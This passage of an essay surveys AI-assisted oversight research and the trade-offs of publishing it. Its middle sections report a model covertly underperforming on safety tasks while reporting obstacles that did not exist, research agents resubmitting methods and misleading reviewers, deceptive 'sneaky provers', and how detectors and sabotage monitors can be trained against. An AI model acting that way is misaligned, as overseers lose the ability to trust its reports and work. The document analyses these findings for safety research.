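Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had little time to check them. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though the training used only a small model as the checker and no human verdicts. When the researchers trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge. Ordinary outcome training may therefore make a model harder to supervise while improving it.

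The method has a measured alignment tax. Training for checkability improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. If ordinary training would raise a model from 60% to 80% (invented figures), the checkable version would reach about 70%. That is better than the starting model, but a customer would compare it with the 80% rival. This is the opposite of the case that best supports the adoption argument. Companies are unlikely to develop such a method on their own for products that people judge by their answers, and spillover is small for the same reason.

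A developer could try to avoid the tax by having one model find the answer and another rewrite the solution for the checker. The rewritten solution might be a good argument for the answer without being the reasoning that produced it. Such an argument is enough to check whether a sum is right, but it wouldn't reveal why a model recommended a particular action.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how long the benefit would last. The experiment used an answer key to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, and scalable oversight is most needed for problems that don't have one. The game also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, who became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so whoever runs the game has to keep that model from being used or copied.

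### AI that does alignment research

In the first three agendas, AI helps people check particular answers. The fourth is more ambitious and has AI do the safety research. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes OpenAI's 2023 plan to develop a training method for an automated alignment researcher, validate the result and stress-test the whole process. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives the main reason for trying this. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce, they probably won't have enough time.

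The strongest evidence that part of this can work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures with existing tests, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and posted the score where the others could see it. Each failure had three to five tests, and the score for one test was:

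share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 60% to 80% on a test, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests. That mean is zero if the score on any test doesn't improve, so the agents couldn't do well by solving one test and neglecting the rest.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of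 roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to train. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 nearly reproduced Anthropic's alignment work.

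The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. That check limits the alignment tax but doesn't prevent spillover, because a method that raised those scores would have passed. Spillover probably comes more from the team of agents than from the trained models. A team that can improve any score by proposing, testing and sharing methods would work just as well on a coding score. Companies have strong reasons to build such teams for capabilities research, so safety researchers who build one for alignment probably speed up that research very little.

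It is less clear that this helps people supervise. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. That makes the research easier to follow, but nobody tested whether people could spot a bad method from the papers, and there were 1,601 to read. The monitoring caught cheating in 39 runs. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

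They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability under this approach. Thirty-minute experiments work for failures that show up quickly. Some of the most serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on them would take far longer, while much capability research would still get quick feedback. Automating both kinds of research could therefore widen the gap between alignment and capability.

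*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how automated research can fail without sabotage when there is no good test for the work. The research looks convincing, human and AI reviewers miss the same systematic errors, and the developer wrongly concludes that the next model is safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because a developer that knows it has failed can stop.

Recent evidence also suggests that models can do safety work badly without telling anyone. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi quotes a report from OpenAI's alignment researchers, who noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16%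 under the capabilities description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

The most likely explanation is fairly innocent. Much safety research involves jailbreaks and training models to misbehave, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid such work without learning to disclose that it does. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Zvi said there was no evidence that the model was holding back strategically. But most of the gap remained after the team removed cases where the model openly refused or wrote down a decision to hold back, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss most of it. Whatever the cause, a model that works harder on capabilities than on safety produces differential progress in the wrong direction.

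### AI that judges alignment research

Automating the less measurable research would require models that can tell a good proposal from a bad one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability using model-written proposals for AI safety experiments. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

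The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost every model was statistically close to guessing.

Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, so the human figure is less impressive than it looks. A reader commented on the forum version of *TASTE* that the models had no such discussion. One of the test's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. So the test shows that current models are poor at predicting quick expert opinion, but it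 can't show whether the experts were right about which research would succeed.

The same discussion contains a direct argument about spillover. One reader thought the test was almost the same as a test of general research taste, which Anthropic could then train its models to pass. Its creator gave several answers:

- Developers will build tests of taste for easily checked research anyway, because measured results are cheaper than expert opinions.
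- Training on one hard-to-check test probably doesn't transfer well to others. If it did, models would already be much stronger.
- The test is small, so most of its effect will come from its method for collecting reliable judgements, which the creator expects safety researchers to use more than capabilities researchers.

The creator also conceded that transfer may improve, and that a large collection of such tests would help developers find training methods that transfer. If taste for safety research doesn't transfer, the test causes little spillover, but training on it also won't produce good judgement about safety problems unlike the ones tested. The more useful the training is for safety, the more likely it is to help with other research.

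TASTE scores don't follow general ability, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier of agent work but scored near chance. This is little reassurance so far, because scores that are mostly noise won't correlate with anything. *Safetywashing* says a good safety benchmark should have a low correlation with capability, but we can't tell much about whether TASTE does until some models do well on it.

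Others are working on research judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) and *rTaste* (2026) appeared in October and *IdeaTaste* (2026) in November, and none of them is specific to safety. In *rTaste*, agents read a new paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. *IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models found similar topics and methods but seldom the same concrete approaches.

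Models can also be far too lenient when judging research. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise unsound research proposals, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal experts rated sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. The prompt mostly changed how strict the model was, so a lab that relied on the model would still pass a lot of bad research or reject a lot of good research.

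Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that capabilities research has these problems too. If poor judgement slows many kinds of valuable automation, it also slows the dangerous kind, and companies will spend heavily on fixing it. But he acknowledges that the fix could come after capabilities research has already taken off, and that conceptual alignment research may be harder to evaluate than ordinary science because people can often do little more than think about it. He therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research early and use it to test ways of evaluating the rest of alignment research.

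### Speeding up the abilities that alignment needs

Some researchers would go further and improve those abilities on purpose. Greenblatt and Stastny, in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, want AI to be able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. A project at Redwood Research aims to improve conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions where nobody has access to the right answer, as in philosophy. Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's strategic competence, so that models might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that the same competence would help a misaligned model take over.

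The timing matters more here than the total amount of progress. Suppose AI will be able to automate safety research in 30 months and will become uncontrollable in 36, which leaves six months of automated safety work. If a project brings the first date forward by four months and the second by one, the useful period grows from six months to nine. People doing work that AI can't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty, still lose a month. If the project brings both dates forward by four months, the useful period stays at six and everyone else loses four. (All these figures are invented.)

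A critic of such proposals thinks the second outcome is more likely. Models' weak reasoning on questions without a clear right answer holds back AI research in general, not only alignment research. Narrow improvements have also spread before. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' mathematics, and asking a model to think step by step, which once looked harmless, helped lead to reasoning models. The critic would change their mind if someone showed a method that improved one narrow ability in a language model and couldn't be reused to improve others.

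The critic also questions whether a lack of ability is the obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI. People also need systems they can trust, and ordinary progress seems more likely to provide ability than trustworthiness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, evidently could have done more on the safety tasks than it did. Direct work on trustworthiness would help with the handover at least as much as work on ability, with less capability spillover.

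Supporters sometimes answer that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project can't add anything. The critic points out that this conflicts with the claim that improving conceptual reasoning is tractable and neglected. If companies have overlooked an easy gain, finding it speeds them up, and if they haven't, the project probably won't help safety much either. Supporters could avoid this problem by finding work that is neglected because it has little commercial value, which may include some kinds of philosophy. But they have to show that this is true of the particular method, and so far nobody has.

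Of the four agendas, critics have the best evidence of helping people, but companies will build most critics anyway. Safety researchers have a stronger case for working on critics that catch deliberate sabotage, on debate with judges who lack skill rather than information, and on checkable solutions, because commercial demand for these is weak. The case for deliberately improving research judgement or conceptual reasoning is the weakest, because the benefits and the spillover depend on the same transfer between tasks. In the table, M marks an answer that rests mainly on measurement, and J marks one that rests mainly on judgement.

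| Agenda | Would others do it soon? | Raises general ability? | Helps people supervise at fixed ability? | Does the help last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Unlikely with human judges (J) | Somewhat, in a related method (M) | Yes if the judge lacks information, otherwise mixed (M) | Doubtful far above human level (J) |
| AI critics | Yes, already in products (M) | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | Partly, but people may drop out (J) |
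| Prover-verifier games | Unlikely (J) | About half as much as ordinary training (M) | Yes, in school mathematics (M) | Unknown without an answer key (J) |
| Automated research on measurable failures | Yes (J) | Little directly, but the tools are general (J) | Untested (J) | Fixes carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger (M) |
| AI research judgement and conceptual reasoning | Yes for most of it (J) | Probably, if it works (J) | Not yet, as models judge proposals poorly (M) | Unknown (J) |

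## Publishing, delaying or withholding oversight research

A team that decides to develop an oversight method must also decide who gets to see it. In most sciences this choice rarely comes up, because an unpublished result is of little use to anyone. But an AI company can find a better way to grade research plans and use it to train its next model without telling anyone.

Secrecy therefore prevents less spillover at a frontier developer than elsewhere. If a nonprofit that trains no large models withholds a result, almost nobody's AI gets more capable. If OpenAI withholds one, its own models still improve, so secrecy prevents only the part of the speed-up that would have come from rivals.

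### The options

| Option | Adoption by rivals | Outside checking | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, data and code | Easiest, even for small teams | Best, if others can repeat the experiment | Largest and soonest |
| Paper without data | Possible for teams that can afford to rebuild the data | Readers can criticise the argument but can't easily repeat the result | Mostly among well-funded developers |
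| Delay, then publish | Later | Later, so mistakes last longer | Smaller, because rivals may find the method themselves in the meantime |
| Sharing with chosen developers or reviewers | Only by the chosen developers | By a few people, often under confidentiality | Limited to those developers, unless it leaks |
| Internal use only | None, unless rivals guess the method or hire someone who knows it | By the company's own staff | Limited to the company's own models |

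Few releases are as complete as the one in the first row. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces (records of what the system did) needed to reproduce a run. A release with code but no traces gives rivals much of the capability, while reviewers can't easily tell whether the reported result was typical or the best of many attempts.

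Sharing with one chosen developer can also cause problems. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, and gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had not clearly told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about this arrangement, and the public learned of it only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But a company can still use such problems to check whether a step scorer works, which could improve its models without training on the problems.

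### Why the adoption argument needs rivals to know

The adoption position is a claim about the whole industry, so it depends on rivals learning the method. Publishing the method also gives them the capability. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the outcome depends on what rivals do next.

Suppose five similar developers each have a separate 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. One of them invents an oversight method that cuts that chance to 1% for any developer that uses it to supervise its models. A developer that uses the method only to improve performance moves faster, and its chance rises to 2.25%.

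| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the method | 9.6% |
| The inventor keeps it and uses it for oversight | 8.7% |
| All five developers use it for oversight | 4.9% |
| The four rivals take only the performance | 9.6% |
| One rival uses it for oversight and three take only the performance | 8.5% |

Industry-wide oversight is worth about five times as much as oversight at one company. But if every rival uses the method only to improve performance, publishing cancels the inventor's own gain. With these figures, one conscientious rival is enough to make publication slightly better than secrecy. If the extra speed raised a careless rival's chance to 3%, three of the four rivals would have to be conscientious. DeepSeek is a warning here because it kept the parts of oversight methods that improved its models and dropped most of the human checking.

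### Whom a publication helps

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most systematic treatment of such decisions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote about deliberate misuse and asked when a publication helps attackers more than defenders, but suggested that the framework could also cover people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of avoiding its risks. For oversight research, the "attacker" would then be a developer that takes the capability and neglects supervision, and the "defender" would be a developer that uses the method to catch errors, though one company can be both.

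A publication changes little for people who would have gained the knowledge anyway or who can't use it. It matters most to those in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The scientific insight in a release helps strong teams that had nearly reached it, the code helps weaker teams, and the trained weights help teams that can't afford the training. By the same reasoning, a set of step labels mostly helps teams that understand the method but can't pay the labellers.

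The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. Software flaws are a favourable case, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Nuclear engineering is an unfavourable one, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security more often than publishing software flaws does. Many AI attacks exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

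The case for publishing oversight methods is stronger than the case for publishing voice cloning, because an oversight method is itself a defence. It is weaker than the case for publishing software patches. A company that reads about a good critic model may use it only to raise its own model's scores, and human review can't be installed remotely the way a patch can.

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss detectors, using the example of Grover, a system that writes fake news and can also detect it. Grover's developers found that when the detector filtered Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Retraining the detector on many of those articles helped, but Shevlane and Dafoe still saw this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. A monitor that looks for sabotage by AI agents has the same weakness, because anyone with a copy can train a model to get past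 it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make. If ten teams each assume that another will publish, all ten may publish. This rule conflicts with estimating spillover by subtracting whatever others would have done anyway. Subtracting gives a better idea of what one release changes, while the rule guards against everyone making the same excuse. But the rule achieves little if only safety researchers follow it and companies go on publishing.

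### OpenAI's labels and its later secrecy

When OpenAI announced its process supervision results in 2023, it released PRM800K, the full dataset of roughly 800,000 step labels. OpenAI said it did this "to encourage related research", and it also hoped other developers would adopt the method.

OpenAI's release of the labels probably helped universities and small companies most, since a company like Google could have paid for its own. It also helped outside researchers show how poorly a judge trained on the labels did on ProcessBench. The labels could equally have helped a company that only wanted a model better at mathematics, but this did little visible harm, because DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model without process rewards.

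OpenAI, by contrast, published little about how it trained o1, and showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. In September 2024 it explained this choice by citing the user's experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning. The last is a real safety consideration, because a company has more reason to train the reasoning to look presentable if customers see it, and such training can hide a bad plan. But hiding the raw reasoning also prevents outsiders from monitoring it.

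The secrecy also made the adoption argument harder to support. OpenAI had released its labels to promote process supervision, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had used the method in its own most important model. Defenders of the argument had to guess, as AE Studio did when it offered o1 as evidence.

The secrecy did little to protect OpenAI's lead, since DeepSeek followed with R1 within months. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, selling the product shows competitors that those methods work.

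### Secrecy by default

The AI safety company Conjecture had already tried to write rules for this problem. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and lists five examples. Three are leaks of code, techniques or theories for training networks faster. The other two are letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster, or is only interested in doing so, because either would draw attention to the technique.

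Conjecture classes projects as secret (known only to named individuals), private (known to certain groups) or public. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Before Conjecture publishes private results, every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. It was considering Paul Christiano, among others, as one of those outsiders. Outside approval is a sensible protection against the motivated reasoning that worried Hendrycks. But the policy gives much more detail on who decides than on how they should decide. Apart from the five examples, it leaves the criteria to the project leader and a coordinator.

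Conjecture justified keeping these groups small with a simple formula:

chance that a secret holds = (chance that one person keeps it)^(number of people)

If each person is 99% likely to keep a company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. If 300 people know the secret, the chance is only 5% even at 99% each. This calculation assumes that people act independently and that every leak is equally bad, but it shows why a large developer can't count on keeping a method to itself for long.

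Conjecture also acknowledged in the policy that secrecy has drawbacks. It wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that all of their value comes from sharing them. Teams that can't talk to each other may also duplicate work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mostly on the theory of alignment, had gone further four years earlier. MIRI (2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety. One reason was that some of its researchers avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet checked whether an idea might help capabilities. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them postpone the check until they considered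 publishing an idea.

MIRI used two examples from mathematics to illustrate what it would and wouldn't publish widely. The first is interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks the range a number could lie in. For example, if a number is between 1.9 and 2.1, the computer calculates that its square root is between 1.37 and 1.45. This guarantees a limit on the error but won't speed up any calculation. MIRI would want to spread an alignment result of this kind as widely as possible. The second is probability theory, which was central to discovering methods that recognise pictures of cats, though it can't recognise them by itself. MIRI thought long delays might be right for results like that, because it can take years to see where an idea leads.

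It made an exception for the case where existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, because new theory would then have little time to affect capabilities, and most of its impact would come from direct use in making those systems safe. On that reasoning, the case for long delays is weaker today than in 2018, at least for slow theoretical work.

MIRI's distinction also applies to practical oversight methods. Prover-verifier games make solutions easier to check but improve accuracy less than ordinary training does, so they resemble interval arithmetic. A general method for grading research plans is more like probability theory. This is a problem for the adoption argument, because rivals have the least commercial reason to adopt the methods that are safest to publish. The methods that would spread without help would also spread capability gains.

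Interpretability researchers had a similar argument in 2023. Nate Soares of MIRI supported their work but urged them to keep it private if it began to yield understanding that could significantly advance capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued on LessWrong that no single rule fits every result. They proposed showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. Others wanted nearly all ideas about AI shared only among trusted alignment researchers, because it's hard to tell in advance which ones will help.

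One interpretability finding has already been used in capabilities research. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the standard language-model architecture, tested their ideas on a small copying task drawn from Anthropic's research on "induction heads", which are parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. This isn't evidence of a large speed-up, but it does show why a rule based on the researcher's purpose is unreliable, because the original work was meant to help people understand models and others used it to help build them.

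### A six-month delay

Google DeepMind reportedly delays some papers rather than keeping them secret permanently. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company said it remained committed to publishing research.

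In principle, a short delay can preserve most of a lead. The benefit that rivals get from a release is roughly:

months gained by rivals = months until they would find the method anyway − months of delay

If rivals would need eight months to find a method on their own, publishing it immediately saves them eight months. A six-month embargo reduces that to two. After eight months, publishing saves them no time, so the developer might as well publish and let outsiders check the method.

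Delaying publication to keep a lead helps safety only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. A rival that wants the method for oversight may also release another model before getting it. If other developers are moving at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, about twice the old one, a six-month delay now covers as much progress as a year-long delay used to.

DeepMind's embargo was reportedly meant to stop competitors from benefiting, and wasn't mainly a safety measure. Former researchers also said that the company held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A safety embargo would instead delay the techniques that make models more capable and release evidence of failures quickly, because outsiders need that evidence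 to judge whether a model is safe.

Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies' growing secrecy as one reason AI progress is slowing, since ideas no longer pass so easily between them. People who worry about spillover might welcome the slowdown, but secrecy also slows the spread of safety ideas, and each company may have to rediscover what another already knows about its models' failures.

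Delaying publication may also make it harder for a company to hire and keep researchers. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind made nearly half of the hires for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth three years later. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. Staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and shares in companies about to go public, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the latest year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. They took at least some of what they knew with them, so competitors may learn about a result before a six-month embargo on the paper ends.

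### Evidence that only a reviewer can see

In 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research aimed at improving capabilities, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It does publish a lot of safety research, including Constitutional AI and the experiments with automated alignment researchers. This kind of rule works if each result is clearly either safety or capabilities research. When an oversight method also improves capabilities, somebody at the company has to decide which category it belongs in.

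The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment are the clearest recent example of the conflict, although they concern evidence about the pace of research rather than an oversight method. Anthropic gave METR internal data and kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". thezvi notes that the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A government would want that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue, but a competitor could use it to keep up.

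ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, as saying that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons could be sincere, but a company that cared only about its market position would have removed much the same pages. In Anthropic's favour, it let METR publish the uncomfortable conclusion that its progress had roughly doubled, at a time when its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. However, investors may have liked the news, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

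Access to the private report allowed METR to do some of the checking that the redactions prevented. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public version of an August report with the private one. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which nobody could have discovered from the public version alone.

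Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data under the arrangement, and METR said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Still, this kind of outside review is becoming a regular practice. Earlier in the year, METR had read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic left out of the public version (METR, 2026). The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported giving independent evaluators much closer access.

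A developer could use the same arrangement for an oversight method that it considers too useful to publish. An outside team would test whether people using the method catch more of the errors made by a model of fixed ability, then publish the result without the training recipe. Rivals would benefit from learning that the method works, but regulators and customers would learn this too.

### Matching the release to the result

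The case for publishing is strongest for negative results. DeepSeek's short account of why it gave up process reward models saved other developers some effort, so it probably had a little capability spillover. It also gave safety researchers some of their best evidence about which oversight methods companies keep and which they drop. Companies have commercial reasons to hide results like these, but it is hard to justify hiding them on safety grounds.

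Researchers should also publish in full their tests of whether a method helps people supervise better, including the human verdicts. A reader needs these to check the safety claim, and they are much less useful for training than a complete set of labels. OpenAI could, for example, have released a few thousand labelled solutions for checking its scorer and kept the rest private. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and publish those first.

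For methods with a positive alignment tax, such as checkable solutions or MONA, researchers have good reason to release working code as well. Few companies will rebuild a method themselves if it makes their product slightly worse, and spillover is small. Researchers also have good reason to release critics for ordinary code, because companies already sell them and withholding another would delay capability progress very little.

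Developers should publish how a sabotage monitor works and how often it fails, because other developers need this information, but they should keep the exact version in use private, for the reason the Grover detector illustrates. A reviewer with private access can check the reported error rates.

A method with low spillover can still be unsafe to publish. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment techniques also help governments and companies censor or manipulate people. If a model learns from written principles, whoever controls its training can replace those principles with a party line, and better training makes the model follow that line more faithfully. They recommend better auditing and competition between models rather than stopping alignment research. Their concern applies more to methods for steering what a model will say than to tools that find mistakes in a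 proof or a program.

Withholding makes the most sense for a general method for judging research that no program can check. Such a method could speed up AI research, and every rival would want it for that reason alone. Delaying publication, or sharing the method only with developers that commit to using it for oversight, would limit how far the speed-up spreads. Neither step would stop the inventor's own models from improving, so a frontier developer that takes this risk seriously has to decide whether to build the method at all before deciding whom to share it with.
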